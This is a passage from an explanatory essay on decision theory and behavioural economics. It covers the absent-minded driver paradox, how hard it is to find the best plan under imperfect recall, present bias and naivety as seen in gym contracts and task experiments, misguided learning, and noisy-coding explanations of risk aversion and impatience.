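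*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on work that matches each way of assigning odds with a way of evaluating a change of policy. An agent that counts each exit separately should assume, when it considers a change at one exit, that its policy stays the same elsewhere. An agent that counts as halfers do should assume that the change applies at every point it cannot tell apart from this one. The best advance plan passes both tests. On this account, the driver goes wrong when he uses odds that count some nights twice and also assumes that a change of policy applies at both exits.

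Wei Dai would have the driver ignore the probability that he is at the first exit and follow the plan he made in the bar, either by remembering it or by working it out again at the exit. This is the advice of *updateless decision theory*, which chooses a whole policy from the standpoint of someone who has not yet set out. It works without a coin, and the woman with the key would choose the flowerpot if she followed it. But Wei Dai admits that ignoring the probability is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

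Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), largely agrees with Aumann and colleagues. He accepts that the driver values his plan differently once he is on the road, but sees no serious danger that the driver will abandon it. Piccione and Rubinstein stayed undecided. They called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but in their response to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why a driver who will soon face identical circumstances should regard a change of mind as a single event.

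The same response describes a test in which the driver can control what happens later. A computer program works out his choice at each exit, then offers to replace itself with a program that drives on with some fixed probability from then on. If that probability is 1/3, accepting looks worth 9/5 and refusing 8/5, provided that he refused any earlier offer. But a driver who accepts such offers would accept at the first exit every night and average 1. The calculation is still wrong even though he controls the later exit, because it relies on a false belief about what he did at the earlier one. This favours keeping to the plan, whichever account of the odds is right.

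### How hard the best plan is to find

The driver can find his best plan with one line of calculus, but larger problems are much harder. The value of a plan is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that the reverse also holds, so that for any polynomial one can construct a decision problem with imperfect recall whose plans have those values. The driver's curve has a single peak, but a polynomial in many variables can have many, and no one knows a fast general method for finding the highest.

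Finding the best plan with imperfect recall is therefore *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Fast methods exist for a single agent with perfect recall, but with imperfect recall the problem is hard even if all the agent's decision points look alike and no path is longer than three moves. In that case, under a standard assumption, no fast method can get as close to the best value as one likes.

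The difficulty of finding a plan that passes the agent's test also depends on what the agent assumes about its policy elsewhere. If it assumes the rest of its policy stays fixed, a plan passes when the polynomial has no upward slope in any direction open to the agent. The agent can search for such a plan by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps. But the search may stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, as happened to the woman with her shed. If the agent instead assumes that a change applies at all the points it cannot tell apart, finding a plan that passes is NP-hard again. The driver's only decision points are two identical exits, so only the best plan passes this test.

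Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons why an artificial agent might have imperfect recall even though computer memory is cheap. A driving assistant that takes over after a human error may have to estimate the driver's skill without being allowed to store information about her. Many copies of one program may run on different people's phones without communicating. Someone may also test a program in simulation before using it, and the copy they then use will have no record of the simulation. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde and several of the same colleagues extend the analysis to games with more than one player.

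Some kinds of forgetting make it easier to find the best plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that an agent that is forgetful but not absentminded always has a best plan that involves no randomness, so it can search among fixed plans. If it forgets only its own past actions, it can find the best plan quickly. For any kind of forgetting, the paper treats each set of indistinguishable decision points as a separate player and applies *regret matching*, a method that gradually shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better.

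## Why do people mispredict their own later choices, and why does experience not correct them?

Most people who break a plan simply want something different when the time comes to act, whereas the absent-minded driver wants the same thing at the exit as he did in the bar. Suppose someone has to choose in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. She will probably choose the seven hours. But if she can choose again on the morning of 1 April, she may well put the work off and do eight hours instead. The example comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which examines what happens to people who foresee this change of mind and to people who don't.

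### Present bias

Economists usually describe the change of mind with two numbers. The ordinary discount factor, δ (delta), applies again for each day of delay. The other number, β (beta), applies only once, to everything after today. Today's events count in full, tomorrow's count for βδ, the next day's for βδ², and so on. A person whose β is below 1 is *present-biased*.

β discounts all future days equally, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two of them until one becomes today. With a β of 0.7, the seven hours and the eight hours feel like 4.9 and 5.6 in February. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full, while the eight still feel like 5.6.

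In an invented example, a task such as filling in a tax form reduces utility by 10 on the day it is done and adds 13 a day later. β is again 0.7, and δ is so close to 1 that we can leave it out of the calculations.

- Do it today: −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −10 + 9.1 = −0.9
- Do it tomorrow: 0.7 × (−10 + 13) = 2.1

The form is not worth doing today but is worth doing tomorrow. The next day the figures are the same, so it is again worth putting off by a day.

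Someone with a β of 1 fills in the form at once and gains 3. A naive person has a β of 0.7 but believes it will be 1 from tomorrow on. Each day she plans to fill in the form the next day, so she never does. A sophisticated person with the same β knows it will still be 0.7 tomorrow. She doesn't fill in the form today either, but she would pay up to 2.1 for something that forced her to do it tomorrow. The naive person would pay nothing, because she thinks she will do it tomorrow anyway.

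Most people are probably somewhere in between. A *partly naive* person knows that she is present-biased but underestimates how much. Her real β might be 0.7 while the value she expects of herself, written β̂, is 0.8. A small error of this kind can do as much damage as a large one. Suppose that tomorrow is the last day for the tax form. Anyone whose β̂ is above 10/13, or about 0.77, is confident that she will do it tomorrow. If her β is really 0.7, she waits and then misses the deadline, just as a wholly naive person would.

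### The bias and the mistake about it

β describes what someone wants at the moment of choice, and β̂ is part of her self-model. It is arguable whether β is really a matter of wants. One could say that on the day itself she would honestly rather rest than fill in a form, and that nobody is entitled to call this an error. On the other hand, she disowns the preference on every other day. Discounting of a similar shape can also arise from noisy foresight, in which case it would not be a want at all. Either way, β̂ is a belief, and it is true or false.

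Correcting the belief does not remove the bias, so the open-ended tax form still doesn't get done. With other tasks, knowing about the bias is enough to help. Suppose a job takes 10 units of effort on the day it is done, and the reward comes a day later and shrinks by 2 units for every day of delay. The figures are again invented, with β at 0.7.

| Day | Reward for doing it that day | Doing it now is worth | Doing it the next day looks worth |
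|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Tuesday | 18 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Wednesday | 16 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Thursday | 14 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Friday | 12 | −1.6 | 0 |

A naive person puts the job off every day until it is no longer worth doing. A sophisticated person foresees that she will not do it on Thursday or later, so Wednesday is her last chance. On Monday and Tuesday she waits, because she correctly expects to do it on Wednesday. She gains 6, which is less than the 10 she could have gained by starting on Monday but more than the naive person, who gains nothing.

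Self-knowledge can also make things worse. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner 10 tonight, 13 tomorrow and 17 the night after. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the third night because it is worth 0.7 × 17 = 11.9 to her now, but tomorrow she gives in and gets 13. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would give in tomorrow. Drinking the wine then is worth only 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 to her now, so she drinks it tonight and gets 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin found more generally that a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people when the cost comes first, and only to sophisticated people when the pleasure comes first.

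*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) pointed out that having more options can also make a naive or partly naive person worse off. She may pass up a good option because she plans to carry out a better one but never does. For example, a man who would have moved his savings to a decent account this afternoon hears that an evening of research could find him a better one. He keeps planning to do the research tomorrow, and his savings stay where they are.

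### What gym members pay for

When people join a gym, they do something close to betting on their own future habits. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the contracts and daily attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Two of the clubs offered a monthly contract, usually for $70 to $85, that renewed automatically until the member cancelled. They also sold a annual contract for ten times the monthly fee and a ten-visit pass for $100. Since the pass works out to $10 a visit, a member who pays $80 a month and cares only about the price should expect to go at least eight times a month.

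The 866 members who chose the monthly contract without an employer subsidy averaged 4.36 visits a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. Four out of five would have saved money with the ten-visit pass. Those who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 spent.

Monthly members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, which cost her $187. For a fifth of them, the gap was at least four months. Monthly members pay extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months. The monthly contract renews automatically until the member cancels, but an annual member has to renew hers to stay.

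Present bias and naivety together can explain the delay. A member who pays $70 a month and goes four times would save $1 a day by switching to the pass. Suppose cancelling takes $15 worth of trouble. With a β of 0.7, the same trouble tomorrow feels like $10.50, so waiting a day seems to spare her $4.50 and costs her less than a dollar. If she believes she will cancel tomorrow, waiting seems worthwhile, and it seems equally worthwhile the next day.

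DellaVigna and Malmendier simulated such members, assuming that the effort of cancelling varied from day to day around a value of $15. Naive members with a β of 0.7 took more than 60 days on average to cancel, and about a fifth took more than 120, close to the real figures. Sophisticated members took less than 15 days even with a β of 0.5, because they knew that waiting a day would lead to waiting longer. The naive members' delays fit the records only if the effort varies little, because they would cancel too soon if some days were much easier than others.

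Other explanations account for part of the pattern. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee because free visits give her less excuse to stay at home, but she would not take two months to cancel. A forgetful member might be slow to cancel, but if she knew she was forgetful, she would be wary of a contract that renews automatically. Ignorance of the cheaper option is unlikely to explain the choices of 1,566 members whose health insurance plan openly listed a $6 charge per visit alongside a discount on the flat fee. Those who took the monthly contract paid $10.31 per visit. This doesn't rule out pressure from sales staff, which DellaVigna and Malmendier accept as a plausible cause of some of the findings.

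To measure expectations directly, the researchers asked 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall how often they would go in the following month. The average answer was 9.50 visits, more than twice the 4.17 recorded at the New England clubs. The comparison is loose because these were different people on the other side of the country. When asked to suppose that they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass, which suggests that many people choose the monthly contract because they overestimate how often they will go. But the other 18 still chose the monthly contract, so overestimation can't be the whole reason.

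People may overestimate how organised they will be later, both in going to the gym and in cancelling their membership. This explanation is especially hard to separate from naivety about present bias. DellaVigna and Malmendier say it would produce the same findings even without a self-control problem. Their study is therefore better evidence that people mispredict what they will do than of any particular reason they fall short.

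### A test with unpleasant work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, collected predictions and choices from the same people, whereas the gym study's forecasts and visits came from different people. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They also predicted how many they would choose to do when the work was immediate.

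Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83. Their predictions showed little awareness of this. According to the abstract on Rabin's Harvard page, individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias, so someone with a β of 0.83 predicted their choices as though it were about 0.97 or 0.98.

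This is stronger evidence about beliefs than the gym study offers, but again a forecast can go wrong for another reason. A worker might choose 20 tasks for next week and only 18 on the day because she underestimated how dull they would feel. *Times Are Changing* (2022) treats such mistakes about future valuations as separate from naivety, and examines how they can distort measurements of people's time preferences. Augenblick and Rabin found evidence of *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that one's later tastes will be like one's present ones. It changed the number of tasks that people wanted by 4–12%, about as much as present bias did. Learning that she will be impatient would correct a worker's naivety but not her projection bias, because she would still need to learn that she will be tired.

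Some people in similar experiments prefer to get unpleasant work over with early, which a β below 1 cannot explain.

Measurements of β may also depend on whether the chosen work is certain to happen. In many experiments, participants make several choices, and only one, picked at random, takes effect. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when a decision's consequence was both immediate and certain. If this holds up, experiments that leave the outcome to chance have understated the bias. But Reddinger's comparison measures how choices change, not what the workers expected, so it doesn't show that people are more naive than Augenblick and Rabin found.

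### When learning makes the mistake worse

Unsubsidised monthly gym members' cost per visit rose from $17.27 in the first six months to $22.56 in the next six, even though each member could see from her monthly bill and her own memory how wrong her forecast was. If those who seldom went had learned this and left, the remaining members should have gone more often on average, but they went less.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows how someone can learn from every result and still move further from the truth. It describes a person who is certain that her ability is higher than it is. Her results also depend on an external factor she doesn't know, which she tries to infer from them. She updates her beliefs about this factor correctly and takes whatever action looks best.

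Here is an invented case in their framework. A student's average result is

result = a + q − 0.16(e − q)²

where a is her ability, e is her effort and q is how much the course rewards work. Zero means typical on every scale, so a negative e means less effort than usual, not less than none. The best effort is equal to q, and the last term is what she loses by getting it wrong. In fact, her ability is 0 and so is q. She is sure that her ability is 1.

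Suppose she has to keep her effort at 0. Her results average 0, but she expects 1 + q − 0.16q². This equals 0 when q is −0.88, so she concludes that the course rewards work less than most courses do. She is wrong about the course, but her effort is still right and her results do not suffer.

If she can choose her effort, she lowers it to suit her new opinion of the course. The table assumes she keeps each level of effort long enough to learn its average result.

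| Effort | Average result | Her new estimate of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.88 |
| −0.88 | −0.12 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.20 | −1.20 |
| … | … | … |
| −1.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Her results fall each time because she is working too little, but she doesn't realise this and blames the course again. Her estimate of the course settles at −1.25, where she expects a result of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and gets it, so she has no reason to doubt any of her beliefs. Heidhues and colleagues call this a *stable belief*, and they prove that, under certain conditions, an overconfident learner's beliefs settle at a stable belief.

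Stronger incentives make both the student's estimate and her results worse. If the penalty for choosing the wrong effort rises from 0.16 to 0.24, her estimate of q settles at −1.67 and her results at −0.67. A mistake now lowers her results more, so she needs a more pessimistic view of the course to explain them.

Underestimating one's ability does less damage than overestimating it. If the student were sure that her ability was −1, she would do better than she expected and think too highly of the course. With her effort fixed at 0, she would settle on an estimate of 1.25 for q. If she could adjust her effort, she would work too hard, get worse results, and lower her estimate to 0.88. She would lose 0.12, about half of what the overconfident student loses. Heidhues and colleagues prove that an underconfident person never loses more than the amount by which she underrates herself, while an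 overconfident person can lose many times her error.

Sometimes overconfidence does no lasting harm. Suppose that how hard a team's members should work depends only on their total ability. A member who overrates her own ability by one unit will come to underrate her colleagues' combined ability by one unit, so she will estimate the total correctly and choose the right effort.

A belief about self-control could work the same way as a belief about ability, though Heidhues and colleagues do not work out that case. A gym member who is certain of her willpower has to blame her missed visits on something else, such as a busy month or a badly run gym. She may then switch gyms and have the same problem there. Their model predicts something similar, in that an overconfident person may take up a task too quickly and then, once she has become pessimistic about it, drop it too quickly for another.

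An obvious objection is that the student never questions her ability. She has what economists call a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth, so no amount of data can lead her to it. Heidhues and colleagues reply that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves, and they show that the assumption can be relaxed. In another version of the model, the agent starts out unsure of her ability but overestimates her own contribution. She becomes overconfident and ends with the same false belief about the world. The original model does not explain why people overrate themselves, only why more experience can make their choices worse if they do and will not reconsider.

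Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the outside factor, and letting them experiment and gather new information sometimes made these beliefs less accurate.

Experience can also mislead people about their tastes. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2019) argue that people confuse how much they like something with how it compared with their expectations. A traveller who expected too much of a new airline may decide that she dislikes it when she is only disappointed. Similarly, a new gym member who looked forward to every session might stop overestimating her self-control but wrongly conclude that she doesn't enjoy exercise.

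### When people do learn

In other models, experience can correct these mispredictions. *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) divides a person into a planner, who looks ahead, and a doer, who acts in the moment and can be tempted. The planner doesn't know how strong the doer's self-control is, but she can find out by watching what the doer does.

The following figures are invented, but they fit Ali's simplest example. Exercise brings a woman 0.75 in later health. The effort it takes depends on the weather and her mood, and on any morning it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The planner wants to exercise whenever the effort is below 0.75. The doer counts only part of the later benefit. A strong doer counts 80% of it and exercises when the effort is below 0.60, while a weak doer counts 40% and exercises only when it is below 0.30.

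The planner can book a trainer who makes her exercise every morning, however hard it is that day. Booking the trainer is worth 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 a day on average. If she leaves the choice to the doer, she gets 0.27 with a strong doer and 0.18 with a weak one. She should therefore book the trainer only if she thinks her doer is likely enough to be weak.

Experience corrects a planner who is too optimistic about her doer here, but it may never correct one who is too pessimistic. A planner who wrongly thinks her doer is strong leaves the choice open, sees the doer exercise only three mornings in ten, and eventually books the trainer. A pessimistic planner learns nothing about the doer while the trainer is making the decision. Suppose the doer is strong and the planner starts out 90% sure of it. If she ignores the value of learning more, she books the trainer when the doer misses the first two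 mornings, because this lowers her confidence to 75% and she needs 78% to leave the choice open. Even a strong doer misses the first two mornings 16% of the time. The planner then keeps the trainer for good and never learns that she could have managed without one.

Partial commitments avoid this problem. The planner could hand over some money in advance and get a fixed sum back each morning that she exercises. If the sum is worth 0.45, a weak doer exercises exactly when the planner would want her to. She can still stay at home on a bad morning, so the planner keeps learning. Ali proves that people end up choosing as well as if they knew their own self-control, provided they can fully bind the kinds of doer that need it while leaving the others some freedom. Saving meets this condition, because someone can lock up part of her money and still decide whether to save more.

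Ali's planner gives some probability to every strength of will she might have, including the true one. Theorists call this a *grain of truth*. The overconfident student lacks it because she gives no probability to her true ability. How long people stay naive therefore depends partly on whether they allow that they may be wrong about their self-control.

There is evidence that some people do learn from experience to predict their own choices. *Self-Control at Work* (2015) reports that some workers chose dominated contracts, which paid less than the standard contract if output fell short of a target and never paid more. Such a contract makes sense for someone who wants to be pushed to work harder. The workers whose effort rose most as payday approached, a sign of present bias, were more likely to choose these contracts, and their output rose more under them. The link grew stronger with experience,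 as one would expect if the workers were gradually learning about themselves. In the laboratory, too, people can correct their forecasts after one day of work and apply the correction to a different task.

The same thing may be happening in the gym records. Unsubsidised members who started with an annual contract averaged 4.36 visits a month in the first year. Those who stayed on averaged 5.98 in the second, presumably because many of those who seldom went let their contracts end. The second-year figure is rough, since it covers only 35 people. An annual member who has learned that she doesn't go can let her contract end by doing nothing, while a monthly member has to get round to cancelling. Some of the monthly members may have known that they no longer went to the gym, and been wrong only about when they would cancel.

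Ali also gives reasons why learning may be slow. People may start out too optimistic, and their experience may be hard to interpret. Someone who has just joined a gym doesn't know how tempted she will be to stay at home or how much good the exercise will do her, so if she skips a session, she can't easily tell whether she gave in to temptation or sensibly decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. What she learns may also not carry over to other parts of her life. Ali notes that someone can know exactly how much she procrastinates and still misjudge how easily she could become addicted to a drug.

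## Can noisy mental machinery pass for odd tastes in risk and time?

Someone who cares about next year as much as today can still act impatiently if she cannot foresee next year clearly. Her wants are ordinary and her reasoning is sound, but her estimates are imprecise. Present bias, by contrast, explains impatience as something a person wants at the moment of choice. Several economists think that imprecise estimates account for much of what looks like a taste for early rewards or a dislike of small risks. Their explanation requires people to allow for their own imprecision.

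### Two drivers and a pothole

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a driver who sees a pothole in the distance and has to decide whether to swerve. Swerving would lower her utility by 2. Hitting a pothole lowers it by 1 on average, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1 across potholes. From this far away, her impressions of this loss are right on average, but each one contains a random error with a variance of 9.

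The best she can do is to combine what she sees with what she knows about potholes in general, using a Bayesian formula:

estimate = prior mean + w × (signal − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior mean is the cost she expected before she looked, and the signal is the cost her impression suggests. Here the weight w is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose hitting this pothole would cost 4. Her signal is 4 on average, so her average estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3. Since 1.3 is less than 2, she usually drives on and hits it. An onlooker with a better view might conclude that she doesn't care about her car.

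She is right to give her impression so little weight. Bad potholes are rare on this road, and large errors in judging their size from this distance are common, so a pothole that looks enormous is probably an ordinary one she has misjudged.

A second driver sees no better than the first but takes her impressions at face value, giving them a weight of 1 as though her noise variance were zero. The table compares the two drivers, assuming costs and errors both follow a bell curve.

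| | Allows for her noise (w = 0.1) | Trusts her impressions (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the pothole that costs 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Chance that she swerves round it | 1% | 75% |
| Chance that she swerves round a pothole picked at random | less than 0.1% | 38% |
| Average cost per pothole | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The trusting driver usually avoids the bad pothole, but she overreacts to potholes in general, swerving around many that would have done little harm. The careful driver misjudges the rare bad pothole and reacts too little to it, but she is right about how reliable her mental machinery is. The trusting driver is wrong about this, so only she has a false self-model.

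### Turning down a good small bet

Many people would take $5 for certain over a 50% chance of $10.50, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists usually explain caution by saying each extra dollar is worth slightly less than the one before. This explains caution about large sums, but over a few dollars the difference is tiny. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if the difference were large enough to explain why people refuse small bets, they would also have to refuse extremely favourable large ones.

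*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) suggests that people who refuse such bets want as much money as they can get on average but have only a rough impression of the amounts. The argument starts from how people judge quantities at a glance. Telling 20 dots from 24 is about as hard as telling 40 from 48, because accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. This would happen if the brain recorded numbers on a logarithmic scale, where doubling always covers the same distance, and added a random error of the same typical size everywhere. Recording numbers with random error in this way is an example of *noisy coding*.

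Khaw and colleagues accept the obvious objection that written amounts are exact and nobody picks $20 over $22 by mistake. But they think people fall back on rough impressions when a choice would take some arithmetic, even if they could repeat the exact figures. Some evidence suggests that written numbers also produce such impressions. People take longer to say which of two numerals is larger when they are close together on a roughly logarithmic scale.

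Suppose a person can have an amount C for certain or an amount X with probability p. The argument then runs as follows:

1. She forms an impression of each amount on the logarithmic scale, with noise variance ν². The amounts she might be offered vary on the same scale with variance σ².
2. She allows for the noise by moving both impressions towards the usual amount, using the weight w = σ²/(σ² + ν²).
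3. This shrinks the distance between them, so that X typically looks (X/C)^w times as large as C, when it is really X/C times as large.
4. She usually takes the gamble if p × (X/C)^w is greater than 1. She is equally likely to take either option when X/C = (1/p)^(1/w).

With an invented weight of 0.9, $10 looks only 1.87 times as large as $5. An even chance of winning $10 therefore looks worth 93% of the $5, and she tends to take the $5. She is indifferent when the prize is 2.16 times the certain amount, such as $10.80 against $5 or $108 against $50. In both cases she demands 8% more than a fair prize. If she were cautious only because extra dollars were worth less to her, that premium would shrink almost to nothing as the stakes fell.

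In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would pay five cents for an even chance of winning a prize. One participant accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents, 7% more than the 10 cents that would make the bet fair.

Khaw and colleagues tested their theory on 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. The gamble had a 0.58 probability of paying off in every choice, the certain amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was up to four times the certain amount. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would not treat the choices as arithmetic problems. As the theory predicts, how often the students gambled depended mainly on the ratio between the two amounts and hardly at all on their size. The theory also fitted the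 choices better than standard models in which people value each extra dollar less than the one before and make random errors.

A student who fully trusted her impressions would use a weight of 1. She would waver as much as anyone else with the same noise, but she would take fair gambles half the time and so would look indifferent to risk. The students whose choices were most erratic also tended to be the most cautious, as expected if people allow for their noise. Garcia and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots were also more erratic and more cautious about gambles. They need not have known how noisy their judgments were, since a habit that suits the noise would have the same effect.

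In this theory, the same shrinkage that makes people cautious about gains also explains why they often gamble to avoid a loss. To someone with a weight of 0.9, an even chance of losing $10 looks only 93% as bad as a certain loss of $5, so she tends to gamble.

Noisy coding can also explain why the description of a choice matters. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Or suppose she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, she can have $1,500 for certain or an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Yet when Kahneman and Tversky posed problems of this kind, most people took the certain option in the first and gambled in the second, which no consistent taste about final wealth can explain. Under noisy coding, the choices can differ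 because people form an impression of each amount as the problem states it before they add anything up.

### Impatience without a taste for early rewards

Gabaix and Laibson apply the Bayesian formula to delayed rewards. They assume that a more distant event is harder to picture, and pay particular attention to the case where the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, t. If a is the noise variance for a delay of one day divided by the prior variance, the weight becomes

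w = 1/(1 + at)

If the prior mean is 0, a reward that is really worth u looks worth u/(1 + at) on average. Its apparent value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that, a pattern economists call *hyperbolic discounting*. Gabaix and Laibson call it *as-if discounting* here because the person cares about later rewards just as much as earlier ones.

As-if discounting can make her change her mind. Suppose a is 0.1, and she can have a reward worth 10 or wait ten more days for one worth 13. When the smaller reward is thirty days away, the two look worth 10/4 = 2.5 and 13/5 = 2.6 on average, so she is slightly more likely to prefer waiting. When the smaller reward is available today, she can see that it is worth 10, while the larger one looks worth only 13/2 = 6.5 on average, so she will probably take the smaller one.

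A naive present-biased person changes her mind in the same way. Unlike a sophisticated present-biased person, Gabaix and Laibson's agent would not pay to bind herself, because she expects to see the rewards more clearly later and wants to be free to act on that. Only someone who already knows that the rewards are worth 10 and 13 can predict the change.

Unlike any taste for early rewards, noisy foresight can make an unpleasant event look attractive from a distance. Suppose that events of a certain kind are worth 1 on average, but a particular one is worth −1. With *a* still at 0.1, that event looks worth having, on average, when it is more than ten days away, and looks bad when it is closer. Someone who discounts the future would care less about the event when it is distant, but she would not expect to enjoy it. People who have accepted an invitation months in advance may have experienced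 this effect.

If impatience comes from poor foresight, it should weaken when people or animals understand the choice better. In an abstract computer task, monkeys behaved as though a reward lost 10% of its value with every second of delay, but the same monkeys discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. In another experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, people divided unpleasant work between the present and a later date, and those who had an hour to think about it first chose more patiently. Gabaix and Laibson also point out that people who score higher on intelligence tests tend to be more patient, though this is weaker evidence because intelligent people might simply have different tastes.

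A person who trusted her impressions of the future would not look impatient on average, but she would often be disappointed. Suppose she can take a familiar holiday worth 2 or choose among ten new ones. The values of new holidays are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and her impressions add normally distributed noise with variance 9. The most appealing of the ten looks worth about 4.9 to her on average, so she nearly always gives up the familiar holiday. The one she chooses turns out to be worth only about 0.5 on average, because options that look outstanding usually do so because of favorable errors. A careful person would multiply the 4.9 by 0.1, correctly estimate the value at about 0.5, and take the familiar holiday. To an onlooker, the careful person might seem timid and the trusting one adventurous, although they could enjoy exactly the same things.

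### Asking people how sure they are

Noise in people's heads is hard to observe, but researchers can ask them whether they suspect it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, did this in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Some participants said how much a lottery, such as a 75% chance of $20, was worth to them. On the next screen, they said how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of their answer. Someone who replied 70% had a *cognitive uncertainty* of 30%.

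Others saw balls that a computer had drawn from one of two bags, and estimated the probability that the balls came from the first bag. They then said how certain they were that their estimate was within one percentage point of the best possible one. Participants also forecast the stock market and answered a similar question about their forecast. They expressed some doubt about 83% of the lottery valuations, 93% of the estimates about the bags and 97% of the forecasts.

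The more people doubted an answer, the less it depended on the actual probabilities. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning $20 should add $2 to a lottery's value. Enke and Graeber estimate that it added about $1.46 for people with no doubt and 79 cents for people with 50% doubt. People with more doubt paid more for long shots and less for likely wins.

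Kahneman and Tversky had explained this pattern with *prospect theory*, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. For example, many people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, or to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated such patterns, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. But when Enke and Graeber's participants had no doubt about their valuation of a lottery, the median valuation showed almost no such distortion.

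Enke and Graeber suggest that people start from a middling default answer and adjust it by thinking about the problem, but adjust it less when they find the problem hard. In an online article also called *Cognitive uncertainty*, they give the example of a meeting in April 2011 where intelligence officers' estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound ranged from 30% to 95%. Barack Obama replied, "This is 50:50," which they take to mean that he didn't know.

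To test whether difficulty matters, Enke and Graeber made some of the problems harder without changing the odds. For example, instead of a 10% chance of $20, a participant might see a chance of (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. People then had more doubts, and their answers depended even less on the probabilities. A taste for long shots could not explain this, since that taste should not depend on how the 10% is written.

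Enke and Graeber do not claim that doubt causes the distortion. Doubt may only accompany noise, and a person who sometimes answered at random could produce the same average pattern as one who sensibly stayed near a default. People are also only roughly aware of their own noise. When they faced the same problem twice, those with more doubt changed their answers more, but the correlation was only about 0.3. A person without doubts might be precise or might wrongly trust noisy judgment. Under the Bayesian formula, both would be right on average, so one would have to ask the same question repeatedly and see whose answers varied to tell them apart.

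Doubt also predicts impatience. In Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (2021), people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely as others to follow expert advice to be more patient. People who simply preferred early rewards would seem to have little reason to follow that advice. Enke and Graeber attribute the impatience to noisy impressions, which lead people to treat different delays as somewhat alike. In their explanation, the noise affects how people weigh the delay, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's model it affects how well they picture the reward.

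### Lotteries without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to remove tastes for risk altogether. His participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and what he calls deterministic mirrors, such as 10% of $25 for certain. A mirror contains the same figures as its lottery but always pays the lottery's average, here $2.50. Someone who enjoys long shots might value this lottery at $4, but she has no reason to value its mirror at more than $2.50.

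Participants nonetheless made similar errors with lotteries and mirrors. They overvalued mirrors of long shots and undervalued mirrors of likely wins. They also showed *loss aversion*, giving losses more weight than equal gains, in tasks where they could not lose money. The distortions were often as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and a person's errors with mirrors strongly predicted their errors with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind the leading theories of risk comes from mistakes people make when a problem is complex.

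Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment with the same title, argue that the experiment was confusing. They attribute the match between lotteries and mirrors to the three quarters of participants who made at least one error on questions testing whether they understood the task. The participants' answers were also very noisy. They violated *dominance* five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies, for instance by valuing a clearly worse option above a better one.

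This criticism is serious because misunderstanding could produce Oprea's result even if prospect theory were right. A participant who mistook a mirror for a lottery would value it as one. Any taste for risk would then affect her answer, so the mirror would no longer separate tastes from mistakes.

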